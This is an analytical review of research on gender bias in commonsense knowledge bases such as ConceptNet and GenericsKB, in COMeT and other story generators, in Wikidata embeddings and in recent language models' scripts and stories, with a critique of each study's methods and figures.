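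Averaging five answers from the same model raised its correlation with human ratings slightly, by 0.03 on average, compared with using its single most likely answer. Averaging several different models might remove the peculiarities of each model, which asking the same model again can't do.

Across all 14 scales, the models' average correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. These are higher than the 0.27 to 0.35 from 2011, but not fairly comparable, because they cover many qualities besides gender and involve single words whose human ratings usually came from much larger panels. A fair comparison would require asking current models to rate the 441 actions. Even then, a high correlation might partly reflect memorization, because the human ratings have been online for years and could be in the models' training data.

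## What have audits of commonsense knowledge bases, and of systems trained on them, found about gender?

The crowd ratings and text scores are for actions such as "become nurse", which mention neither women nor men. Audits of commonsense knowledge bases have mostly looked at how statements that name a group portray that group. In the main audit, published in 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues examined ConceptNet and GenericsKB and also tested two programs trained on ConceptNet. Those programs were built on language models from 2018 and 2019, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

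Other researchers still cite the audit, sometimes to support claims it didn't test. For example, *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) cites it when warning that an expanded version of ATOMIC may contain gender biases, although the audit didn't examine the facts in ATOMIC.

### Overgeneralization and disparity

Mehrabi and colleagues looked for two kinds of harm. The first is overgeneralization, which means attributing a good or bad quality to everyone in a group, as in "lawyers are dishonest" or "British people are brilliant". They call the negative kind prejudice and the positive kind favoritism. The prejudice score for a word is the percentage of statements about it that are negative:

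O⁻(S, t) = 100 × |Sₜ⁻| / |Sₜ|

Here

- S is the whole set of statements,
- t is a word for a group, such as "lady",
- |Sₜ| is the number of statements that contain t,
- |Sₜ⁻| is the number of those that are negative.

If a resource has 200 statements about "lady" and ten are negative, the score is 5%. The favoritism score, O⁺, is calculated the same way from positive statements.

The second harm is disparity, or unequal treatment of different groups. A resource might have far more statements about one group than another, or a larger share of negative ones. Mehrabi and colleagues measured both with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

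D_R = average over all words t of (|Sₜ| − mean number of statements)²

D_O⁻ = average over all words t of (O⁻(S, t) − mean prejudice score)²

Suppose "man" and "woman" are the only two words, and 1% of the statements about "man" and 5% of those about "woman" are negative. The mean is 3%, each word is two percentage points from it, and the variance is 4.

### How the audit worked

The researchers took most of their words from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, and added some that it lacked, such as "Armenian". The final list had 329 words in four categories: origin, religion, profession and gender. The gender category has 20 pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man" or "bride" and "groom". It has no words for nonbinary people, which Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

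They then collected every triple in ConceptNet 5.7 that had one of these words as a concept, more than 100,000 in total. They also took about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB that had one of the words as their topic. They turned each triple into a sentence, so (American, IsA, citizen of America) became "American is a citizen of America".

Next they masked the word for the group and ran two classifiers on what remained. The first, a rule-based program called VADER, labels a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The second, a language model, labels regard, which is how a sentence presents the group it is about. The two labels can differ, since a sentence like "The woman mourned her father" is sad but doesn't present her badly.

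The researchers masked the words because classifiers can themselves be biased. A classifier that scored the word "Muslim" negatively would have made harmless sentences look prejudiced.

### What the audit found in the two resources

In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were polarized (positive or negative) by sentiment and 3.4% by regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. These percentages pool the four categories, so they aren't findings about gender.

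GenericsKB's higher rate may be partly due to its use of full sentences, which have more room for a positive or negative word than short triples do.

The largest of these figures appeared in the headline of a news story from the university where the researchers worked. USC Viterbi's *'That's Just Common Sense'* (2022) reported bias in "up to 38.6%" of the "facts" used by AI. That number is the share of biased sentences among only those GenericsKB sentences about the 329 words, which make up about 1% of GenericsKB's 3.4 million sentences. The story describes ConceptNet as the most popular database of this kind, but the corresponding figure for ConceptNet was 3.4%.

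The paper's appendix gives the average share of neutral ConceptNet statements in each category. Subtracting those shares from 100% gives the polarized ones:

| Category | Polarized by sentiment | Polarized by regard |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Gender | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Religion | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Profession | 9.2% | 13.0% |

So ConceptNet has more praise and insults about professions than about women and men. The appendix gives slightly higher overall averages (5.1% and 4.0%) than the main text (4.5% and 3.4%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For GenericsKB, the results by category appear only in charts.

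The gender row combines female words with male ones. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report whether ConceptNet portrays women more negatively than men, which is probably the first thing most readers would want to know. However, the appendix does give the variance of the neutral share across the gender words, and this limits how large the gap can be. If the 20 female words average f% neutral and the 20 male words average m%, the gap between the two groups contributes ((f − m) / 2)² to the variance. For regard the total variance is 2.0, so

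((f − m) / 2)² ≤ 2.0

and f and m can't differ by more than about 2.8 percentage points. For sentiment the variance is 9.1 and the limit is about six points. These limits are approximate, since some of the words may have no statements at all.

Even if similar shares of statements about men and women are neutral, the polarized ones could still differ. For example, if 6% of the statements about each gender were polarized, those about men could be mostly praise and those about women mostly insults.

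The number of statements per word was very uneven. Across all four categories, ConceptNet averaged roughly 300 statements per word, with a standard deviation of about 376 (variance 141,538). GenericsKB averaged roughly 90, with a standard deviation of about 488 (variance 238,277).

Some of this unevenness has little to do with how people see women and men. GenericsKB has a rule against personal pronouns, so the eight pronouns among the 40 gender words, such as "she" and "himself", should have few or no entries.

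Small numbers of statements can also produce extreme scores. A word with only one sentence must score either 0% or 100%. One word in GenericsKB had 100% negative regard, but the audit doesn't report how many sentences that word had.

### How reliable are the labels?

To check the classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB, with three workers per statement. The sentiment classifier's labels matched the human labels 83.1% of the time for ConceptNet and 70.3% for GenericsKB. The regard classifier's labels matched 75.4% and 60.9% of the time, respectively.

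The labels were less reliable for prejudice, the most important category, than these averages suggest. When the regard classifier labeled a statement negative, people agreed that it showed prejudice only about a third of the time (34% for ConceptNet and 33% for GenericsKB). Negative sentiment labels were right slightly more than half the time, but they caught only 26% of the prejudice that people saw in ConceptNet and 43% in GenericsKB.

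People agreed more often with positive regard labels, at least for GenericsKB, where they agreed with 58% of them. If these rates hold for all 30,000 sentences, people would agree with the regard label for 13% to 22% of the sentences, not 38.6%. The true share of polarized sentences would be higher, because the classifier also missed some.

The paper's word clouds show how some of the false alarms may have come about. The phrases labeled negative for "british" include "barking mad", "accident and emergency" and "antisocial behaviour order". These are British expressions, not claims about British people, and they probably come from dictionary entries that mark them as British. Mehrabi and colleagues nonetheless present "british" as a case of extreme overgeneralization.

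The negative phrases for "female" are a similar mixture. "Weaker sex" is an insult, but "cervical cancer" is a disease, and "corruptess" is a rare word for a woman who corrupts others. Most of ConceptNet's links came from Wiktionary, so it has many words like this. The link between "female" and "corruptess" reflects the word's definition and doesn't imply that women are corrupt.

### Why "women cook" passes

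For gender, the stereotypes the audit can't detect are a bigger problem than its false alarms. Sentiment and regard measure praise and insult, and "women cook" is neither. With the group masked, it is also identical to "men cook". A knowledge base in which every cook was a woman and every engineer was a man could get a perfect score, as long as it contained no insults to either gender and had as many statements about women as about men.

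Most of the expectations Herdağdelen and Baroni measured are of this kind. Their raters put "become nurse" and "catch football" at opposite ends of the scale, but neither phrase is flattering or insulting. The audit wouldn't have collected either phrase, since neither is on the list of 329 words. "Nurse" is on the list as a profession, but the audit would measure only whether statements praise or insult nurses, not whether they link nurses with women.

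Favorable statements can also carry a stereotype. Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, point out that people have used the belief that women are nurturing to justify excluding them from professional settings. If the audit flagged a statement that women are nurturing at all, it would count it as favoritism, the same category as "British people are brilliant".

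The audit is therefore better evidence about hostility in ConceptNet than about gender stereotypes. A low score for the gender words means that few statements about them are openly positive or negative, but ConceptNet could still associate cooking, nursing or football with one gender more than another.

### What COMeT and a story generator produced

Mehrabi and colleagues then tested whether systems that learn from ConceptNet have the same problems. They paired each of the 329 words with each of COMeT's 34 relations and kept the ten best answers for each pair, about 112,000 statements in all. In one of them, COMeT completed "ladies IsA" with a sexual slur.

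COMeT's output was much more polarized than ConceptNet. By sentiment, 40.8% of COMeT's statements for the gender words were positive or negative, compared with 4.5% of ConceptNet's. By regard, the figures were 23.9% and 5.9%.

The statements audited from COMeT and ConceptNet aren't comparable, so the results don't show that COMeT made ConceptNet's biases several times worse. COMeT was trained on 100,000 triples from OMCS, while the audit of ConceptNet also covered dictionary entries and other sources. COMeT also had to give ten answers for every relation, even when there was no sensible answer, as with MadeOf for "bride".

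Answers further down such a list tend to be worse. When Bosselut and colleagues tested COMeT in the ATOMIC format, human judges accepted 77.5% of its answers when it gave one and about 56% when it gave ten. An odd or offensive tenth answer is therefore weaker evidence about what the model has learned than an odd or offensive first answer.

The second system was a story generator that other researchers had built by training GPT-2 further on sentences made from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled in the words to make about 3,000 prompts. The system generated 12,000 sentences from these prompts. For some words in the religion category, about 60% of the sentences were negative. For gender, the paper gives only a chart and describes the spread between words as large.

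These stories are hard to interpret, both because they are poorly written and because some of the prompts mention what people "think of" a group, which invites opinions. One of the paper's examples of favoritism is a story about people from Germany who "can speak german" and are "very good at germany". A classifier may well label that as praise, but it's doubtful that the system had learned to prefer Germans.

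### Did the bias come from the knowledge base?

A slur in COMeT's output could come from ConceptNet or from the model's earlier training on ordinary text, and the same uncertainty applies to the story generator's output.

Bosselut and colleagues' experiments show how much COMeT's earlier training on ordinary text matters. The only training triple about mangoes linked them to salsa, but COMeT correctly added that a mango is a fruit. A version without the earlier training answered that a mango is a spice. In the ConceptNet format, 59% of the triples the full model generated weren't in the training set, compared with 36% for the other version. COMeT could learn insults from ordinary text in the same way.

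A fair test would have given the same 329 words to the version of COMeT without the earlier training, and compared the story generator with GPT-2 without the commonsense sentences. Mehrabi and colleagues report neither comparison, so their results show that these systems produce polarized statements but not where the statements came from.

Sotnikova and colleagues compared a version of COMeT trained on ATOMIC with two GPT-2 models trained on sentence pairs for logical inference. Each model continued descriptions of a person from one of 61 groups in a neutral everyday situation, such as holding a cup or going for a walk. The researchers judged a sample of 1,281 continuations themselves. About 28% contained a stereotype they knew of, and the share was similar for all three models.

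So a commonsense knowledge base didn't make COMeT noticeably more stereotyped than the models without one. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge base either, because COMeT started from an older language model than the other two. People also wrote the sentence pairs, which could themselves contain stereotypes.

Gender was among the less stereotyped topics in this study, behind social class, politics and nationality. Of the continuations about "a woman", 76% were negative in tone, but fewer than 10% contained a stereotype. "A trans woman" was the most stereotyped of the gender categories. However, the sample averaged only about 21 continuations per group, and the four judges often disagreed. Two judges chosen at random gave the same answer about stereotypes 61% of the time, and the four never all gave the same one.

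### Removing the polarized triples

Mehrabi and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in COMeT. They ran the sentiment and regard classifiers on its training triples and retrained the model on only those that both labeled neutral. Crowd workers then judged whether statements from each version were neutral and whether they were valid common sense, making about 3,000 judgments per version across three relations (CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty).

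| Measure | All words, original | All words, filtered | Gender words, original | Gender words, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% | 59.2% | 59.3% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |

Across all words, the share of statements that people considered neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. The paper presents this as a trade-off between fairness and quality.

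The results for gender are weaker, and it isn't clear that filtering changed anything for the 40 gender words. These words should account for only about 360 of the 3,000 judgments per version, so the change of 2.5 percentage points in neutrality and the fall of 3.6 points in quality could easily be due to chance.

Removing positive and negative triples from COMeT's training set barely changed the automatic measures, even though the researchers had used the same measures to choose what to remove. For the gender words, polarized sentiment went from 40.8% to 40.7%. If COMeT had mainly been repeating those triples, the drop should have been large. The small effect suggests that most of the polarized output came from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the earlier training on ordinary text. Alternatively, the classifiers may have missed many of the polarized triples or mislabeled many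 of COMeT's harmless statements.

Filtering may have lowered quality by removing useful knowledge. The researchers seem to have filtered the whole training set, not just triples about groups of people. If so, they would have discarded many ordinary facts about birthdays, illnesses and accidents, which tend to contain positive or negative words. They would also have kept stereotypes that are worded neutrally, such as the claim that women cook.

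After filtering, quality fell by about 10 points for religion and 11 for origin, but rose slightly for professions (from 72.7% to 73.0%). The paper doesn't explain why professions differed.

Removing bias from inside a language model can have a similar drawback. Veloso and Schuetze (2026), in *GKnow*, tried switching off the individual units that a model uses to predict gender. This was an unreliable way to remove stereotypes, because stereotyped gender (that a nurse is a woman) and factual gender (that a mother is a woman) were so entangled in the model. They also found that common tests of gender bias can hide the loss of factual knowledge, so a damaged model may look improved.

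### Using a commonsense model to find bias in stories

Researchers have also used COMeT to measure bias in other text. *Event2Mind* (2018) had already used inferences about people's intentions and reactions to reveal gender bias in movie scripts. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to stories written by a language model, looking for bias that isn't explicit. A story in which a woman cries, for example, may suggest that women are weak without saying so.

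They trained GPT-2 on 98,161 short stories and had it write 9,796 new ones. They treated the most-mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to identify that character's gender. Women were the protagonists in 2,078 stories and men in 3,619, so women made up 36% of the protagonists whose gender could be identified. In stories that people had written for the same titles, the figure was 42%.

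The researchers hid the characters' gender behind placeholders, then had COMeT infer the protagonist's traits, feelings and motives. From "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA", it inferred that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed someone. To compare women with men, the researchers used word vectors to measure how close the inferred traits were to lists of words about intellect and appearance.

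The traits of male protagonists were closer to words about intellect, and those of female protagonists were closer to words about appearance. People's stories showed the same pattern, but the gap in appearance was larger in GPT-2's stories. Women's motives had more to do with the body, sex and family, and men's with leisure, money, power and risk. Women were also more likely to make other characters feel good. Male and female protagonists did not differ overall in how pleasant their own feelings were.

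Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences alone. It was right 68% of the time, which they took as a sign of significant bias. But 64% of the protagonists were men. They don't report whether the test set had equal numbers of women and men. If it didn't, always guessing "male" would have been right almost as often.

### What if COMeT is biased too?

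The placeholders provide some protection against gender bias in COMeT itself. COMeT produces the same inferences from "Protagonist made spaghetti" whether the protagonist was originally Tina or Tom, so its bias can't create a difference between two identical sets of stories.

It can, however, determine how a difference in actions is interpreted. Suppose that women bake in 30% of the stories and men in 10%. If COMeT infers that anyone who bakes is caring, the women will seem more caring than the men, but if it infers that anyone who bakes is skilled, the same stories will make the women seem more skilled. If COMeT's association between baking and care partly reflects a belief about the women who usually do it, the study measures that belief along with the stories.

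The results are therefore good evidence that women and men do different things in GPT-2's stories, since the anonymized sentences given to COMeT contained few direct clues to gender. A simple program could guess the gender from the words of a sentence only 57% of the time. The results are weaker evidence that the stories imply women are less intellectual. Testing that would require asking people to read the anonymized stories and describe the protagonist, which Huang and colleagues didn't do.

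Some evidence that such instruments are biased comes from *Commonsense or Stereotype*, an unpublished student project by Huo, Yu and colleagues. The students tested two versions of a later COMeT model, both trained on the same expanded version of ATOMIC. One started from GPT-2 and the other from a language model called BART. The students gave the person in each of 400 events, such as arguing with a designer, a man's name or a woman's name. With 51 relations per event, this made 20,400 inferences for each gender.

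The differences in tone were statistically significant but mostly tiny. In the BART version, positive sentiment averaged 0.123 for women's names and 0.127 for men's. Vocabulary also differed by gender. The BART version used more family words for women, and the GPT-2 version used more words about the home for women and more about money and power for men. But the BART version used more angry words for men, while the GPT-2 version used more for women.

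The two versions had the same commonsense knowledge, so that knowledge can't explain why the angry words went in opposite directions. The underlying language models might explain it, or the difference could be partly chance, since the students compared many categories of words.

In both versions, the inferences for ATOMIC's placeholder "PersonX" were closer to those for men's names than to those for women's names. This suggests that the models treated an unnamed person slightly more like a man, and that placeholders may be less neutral than they look.

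More recent work has found gender differences in stories without using a commonsense model to infer them. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 language models wrote from prompts that differed in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. The stories for sons emphasized agency more and communion (warmth and concern for others) less. This fits the general pattern in the GPT-2 stories, although here the gender is the listener's, not the protagonist's.

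### Audits of encyclopedic knowledge graphs

Several other audits have examined knowledge graphs that store facts about particular people, such as Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database that accompanies Wikipedia. These audits are less directly about common sense, but some measure whether a system links an occupation with women or with men, which the 2021 audit couldn't measure.

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, made the first study of this kind. An embedding represents each person, relation and occupation in the graph as a vector, and programs use the vectors to predict missing facts. In one common type, the score for a possible fact is

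score = (person + relation) · occupation

where each word stands for a vector and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the fact is likely to be true according to the model.

The researchers first tried comparing the scores of Barack and Michelle Obama, but the results depended too much on the two individuals. "Military commander" came out as one of the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men and no women who had it. They then tried moving a person's vector slightly in the direction that makes the model consider the person more male and less female, and checking which occupations became more likely. For this type of embedding, the algebra simplifies to

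change in score = 0.01 × (male − female) · occupation

The person has dropped out of the formula. What remains is very similar to the gender scores that other researchers compute from word vectors.

"Banker" and "engineer" were among the five occupations with the most male scores in the embedding, while "homekeeper" and "nurse" were among the most female. The scores mostly matched the numbers of men and women in Wikidata, which had 6,664 male bankers and 280 female ones. But the embedding doesn't simply copy these counts, because "banker" had a more male score than "priest" even though a larger share of Wikidata's priests were men (21,781 men and 270 women).

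*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) extended this work to 21 regions. It found that programs that predict missing facts treat some occupations as gendered, and that the extent of the bias differs between the Global North and the Global South. A stereotype score from one region might therefore be wrong for another.

These graphs describe real people, so an imbalance in them can reflect who held a job in the past, whom editors chose to write about, or both, and isn't necessarily a stereotype. In *FactNet* (2026), a very large graph that draws on existing knowledge bases, 77% of the people with a recorded gender are men and 22% are women. This figure reflects who gets an entry, since most people would not say that 77% of humans are men. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) describes an open-source tool for checking such imbalances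 by gender, ethnic group, place of birth and other characteristics.

GPTKB, a knowledge base built by extracting facts from a language model, instead records more people as female than male. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) counted about 196,000 triples that give someone's gender as female and 168,000 that give it as male. The audit attributes some of this difference to active debiasing, which it found most noticeable in certain professions. Less common professions still followed traditional gender patterns. The knowledge base had 0.38 women for every man among software engineers and 39.5 among nurses. About 98% of its nurses were therefore women, compared with 90% of nurses in Sweden.

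## What do current language models assume about who does everyday tasks?

Language models newer than those in the 2021 audit can be asked who usually buys the groceries, or to write a script in which somebody buys them. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' answers to such questions with their scripts and stories. The answers described women's and men's roles much as local people did, but the scripts and stories often gave men roles that the answers described as usually filled by women.

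### A survey in four countries

To find out what local people expect, the researchers recruited 695 adults through Facebook ads: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States. They asked each person who in their country most often does each of 12 jobs, such as cook, secretary and engineer, and 10 domestic activities, such as grocery shopping, playing with children and deciding on large purchases. The answers ranged from "almost always done by men" to "almost always done by women".

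This wording refers to what people do, so it avoids the ambiguity of "typically feminine". The scale also runs from -2 to 2, but -2 means men and 2 means women, the reverse of Herdağdelen and Baroni's scale. Kazemi and colleagues convert scores to percentages by treating -2 as 100% men, 0 as 50% and 2 as 0%.

People in all four countries associated caring for the elderly with women and engineering with men. Indians differed from the others on several service jobs. For instance, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men.

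The American answers correlated with official employment figures at 0.95 across the 12 occupations, which is impressive for 30 people. The Indian correlation was only 0.42. It was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and legislator, but about zero for informal ones. The researchers reasonably explain this by pointing out that labor surveys undercount women's informal work, but the respondents may also have been wrong. They were younger, more urban and more educated than most Indians, and may not know who grows food in villages.

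For domestic activities, the researchers found comparable outside figures for eight of the survey's results, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.94. There were 40 results, covering ten activities in four countries, so most remain unchecked. The researchers found no comparable employment figures for Kenya or Nigeria.

### Asking a model and having it write

The eight models were GPT-5.1, four smaller general-purpose models from Meta and Mistral, and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria.

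In the direct test, a model answered the survey question in a sentence or two, under instructions not to refuse or say "it depends". Another model, GPT-4o-mini, converted each answer to the survey's scale.

In the writing test, the model was given prompts such as one for a short video script about an American who works as a doctor. Other prompts were for podcasts, movies, longer videos or images, and no prompt mentioned gender. GPT-4o-mini then identified the main character's gender. Each text scored 2 for a woman, -2 for a man, and 0 if it had no clear main character or the character's gender was unclear.

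The direct answers of the five general-purpose models correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. This is a much closer match than the one between text scores and crowd ratings in 2011, but the models' task was easier because many of the 22 roles have a clear gender association and most of the survey averages come from about 200 people.

When the models wrote text instead of answering questions, their scores moved 0.72 points toward men (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10), equivalent to 18 percentage points. The shift was significant in six of the eight models. The correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23.

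The most extreme example is "cook". The general-purpose models' direct answers implied that 16% of cooks are men, but 79% of the cooks in the models' own writing were men. The next table covers several roles and includes all eight models, so its figures for cooks are slightly different.

| Role | Men's share in direct answers | Men's share in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
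| Grocery shopping | 11% | 50% |
| Hairdresser | 16% | 38% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Medical doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

Fifteen of the 22 roles moved toward men and seven moved toward women. Kazemi and colleagues' explanation for the seven exceptions is that these roles were already so male that they had little room to become more so. That explains why legislators didn't become more male, but not why their male share fell by about 20 points. The models seem to have written about more men overall while dividing roles between women and men less sharply than they did in their answers.

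### Is "cook" a fair example?

"Cook" may exaggerate the effect because the two tests can be interpreted as being about different things. In the direct prompt, the question of who in a country's communities "typically does the following" is followed by the single word "Cook", which a model could easily interpret as a verb that refers to making meals at home. The writing prompts are about someone whose occupation is cooking, which suggests a restaurant. There is no contradiction in believing that women do most home cooking and men hold most restaurant jobs.

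The Yoruba version also had a translation mistake that confused "cook" with "police officer". The appendix refers readers to the paper's limitations section for how the researchers dealt with this, but that section doesn't mention it. But the mistake can't explain most of the result. Even if Yoruba texts made up a quarter of the total and every one had a male lead, removing them would lower the 79% only to 72%.

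Playing with children has neither problem, and it moved almost as far.

### How much depends on the scoring?

Some of the gap could come from comparing a statement about a group with the gender of one character. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of the people who do a task are women. It would answer "most often women", which the researchers convert to 25% men. If 60% of its characters were women, 40% would be men, so the male share would appear to rise by 15 points even though the model's writing matched its estimate. This can't explain cases like playing with children, where the majority changed from women to men.

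The researchers checked this result by scoring the direct answers in three other ways, and the shift fell from 0.72 to between 0.42 and 0.58. When they reduced the direct answers to three categories, to match the scoring of the generated media, the shift was 0.54 and only borderline significant (p = 0.053). The direction of the shift therefore seems more certain than its size.

Two people also labeled the main character's gender in 160 of the generated texts. Both chose a specific gender in only 71 texts, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 97% of those. But they were reading English translations. Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to choose one and may add a gender that the original didn't specify.

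### The language of the prompt

The shift was much larger in some languages than in others.

| Country and language | Men's share in direct answers | Men's share in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% |
| Kenya, English | 45% | 51% |
| Nigeria, English | 43% | 51% |
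| India, English | 47% | 51% |

In English, the generated media were close to balanced. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, the difference between English answers and English scripts was too small to rule out chance. Testing these models only in English could therefore miss most of the problem for users who write in Hindi or Yoruba.

In the English results, the male share in generated media is 51.3% for all four nationalities. Four separate sets of scripts would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the researchers may have pooled them. If they did, the table can't show whether a model writes differently in English about Kenyans and Americans.

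The local languages also seem to count more heavily in the main results. The eight shares in the table average 59%, but the paper reports an average of 66% for the general-purpose models.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern from films and television, where male characters outnumber female ones by about three to one. That fits the direction of the shift, but they didn't trace the shift to any training data. The best clue is UlizaLlama3, the model adapted for Kenya, which was the only one to move toward women (by 0.26, just short of statistical significance). Its developers had trained it further on conversations in which most users were pregnant women and new mothers.

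Grammar and translation may also have contributed. In the Hindi prompt printed in the paper, both the word for "person" and the verb are grammatically masculine, which may suggest a man. The printed Hausa prompt is about "some Nigerians" who work as doctors. A story about a group often has no single main character, and the researchers scored such stories as neutral. This could be one reason Hausa showed so little shift.

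### Does it help to tell the model?

The researchers repeated the writing test with three added instructions. They asked the model to represent genders in a balanced way, not to default to a male protagonist, and to match the real demographics of the country.

The request for balance and the warning about male protagonists each made nearly every model overshoot toward women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to -0.22 with the request and to -0.09 with the warning. The request for realism avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably bring the scripts closer to the survey.

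If a model had followed the request for balance perfectly, half of its nurses and half of its engineers would be women, and its scripts would no longer correlate with the survey at all. A lower correlation is therefore not always a failure, and the overshoot is better evidence that the instruction didn't work as intended.

The overshoot may occur because a model writes each script without seeing the others, and most scripts have one main character. If the model makes that character a woman each time to avoid the usual man, every script follows the instruction but the whole set is unbalanced. A developer who wants half of the characters to be women could choose each character's gender at random and put it in the prompt, but this study didn't test that. It also didn't test an unrelated instruction, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

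### Stereotypes in 30 European languages

Another way to study a model is to measure the probability it assigns to different sentences. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) did this in English and 29 other European languages. It started with 3,565 English sentences that other researchers had written to illustrate 16 stereotypes, such as "women are neat" and "men are leaders", and used machine translation to produce about 71,000 sentences.

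Many languages reveal the speaker's gender through word endings. "I am emotional" in Slovak is "Som emotívny" if a man is speaking and "Som emotívna" if a woman is. Where the sentence itself doesn't change, the researchers added "he said" or "she said". They then calculated how strongly a model preferred the masculine version:

r = M / (M + F)

M and F are the average probabilities, per word or piece of a word, that the model gives to the masculine and feminine versions. The formula printed in the paper swaps M and F by mistake. A value of 0.5 means no preference.

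Models often prefer masculine forms whatever the sentence is about, because those forms are more common in text. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the average r for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones. If a model averages 0.60 on sentences about leading and being tough, and 0.50 on sentences about being neat and caring, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the model's preferences follow the stereotypes.

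All 24 models scored above 1 on average. They associated women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Three of the 16 stereotypes were weak or reversed in most languages: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual.

Larger models had stronger stereotypes, probably because they are generally better at learning patterns in text. Further training to follow instructions didn't consistently weaken the stereotypes, and in some models it strengthened them. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

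EuroGEST mostly covers what people are like rather than which everyday tasks they do. It also measures preferences between ready-made sentences, so a model could slightly prefer "he said" after a sentence about leadership and still write a story about a female leader.

### Stories with more women than men

Several studies have found that models write about women more often than expected, which seems to contradict the shift toward men. Researchers like to use stories because they can expose biases that are harder to see in tasks such as reviewing job applications, as noted in *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories.

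In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation and gave the main character a full name, which the researchers used to infer gender. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only five. Depending on the model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the American workforce.

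Yet the models still ordered the occupations stereotypically. Their order matched people's ratings for about 82% of pairs of occupations, and official employment figures for about 78%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. But the difference is small and could come partly from the employment data, where one figure often covers several occupations.

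A model can overrepresent women in every occupation and still keep the stereotypes. Suppose women are 5% of truck drivers, 40% of lawyers and 90% of nurses in reality, but 30%, 80% and 99% in a model's output. Truck driving is still the most male of the three occupations, and nursing the most female.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harmful output. They note that GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, had male protagonists in 82% of its stories. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

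*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the idea better by following one model, OLMo 3, through its training. Each version wrote about people in 15 occupations in response to prompts that didn't mention gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the original model after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the original model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean writing about them 76% of the time.

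Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because even the original model overrepresented women relative to American employment figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. The first increase is also hard to interpret because the researchers had to word the prompt differently for the original model, a problem that doesn't affect the later increases.

The example answers aren't an obvious cause either. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. Something in the process makes female characters more likely, but the researchers couldn't identify it by counting words.

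### Stories for children

Models can also favor men in English. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected about 148,000 short children's stories from five models and counted words that indicate gender, including names. When the prompt specified no character traits, about 72% of these words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Three of the other four models were similar, and the smallest was close to balanced.

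Adding a trait that psychologists consider stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, lowered the male share of gendered words in GPT-4o's stories to about 61%, which is still a majority. Adding a stereotypically masculine trait, such as assertiveness, raised it to about 76%.

GPT-4o was also one of the models that wrote mostly about women in Chen and colleagues' study. The same model can therefore look biased toward women or toward men, depending on whether it is naming a person with a job or telling a simple story to a child. The studies also measure gender differently, since a story about a girl and her two brothers has a female protagonist but may contain more male words than female ones.

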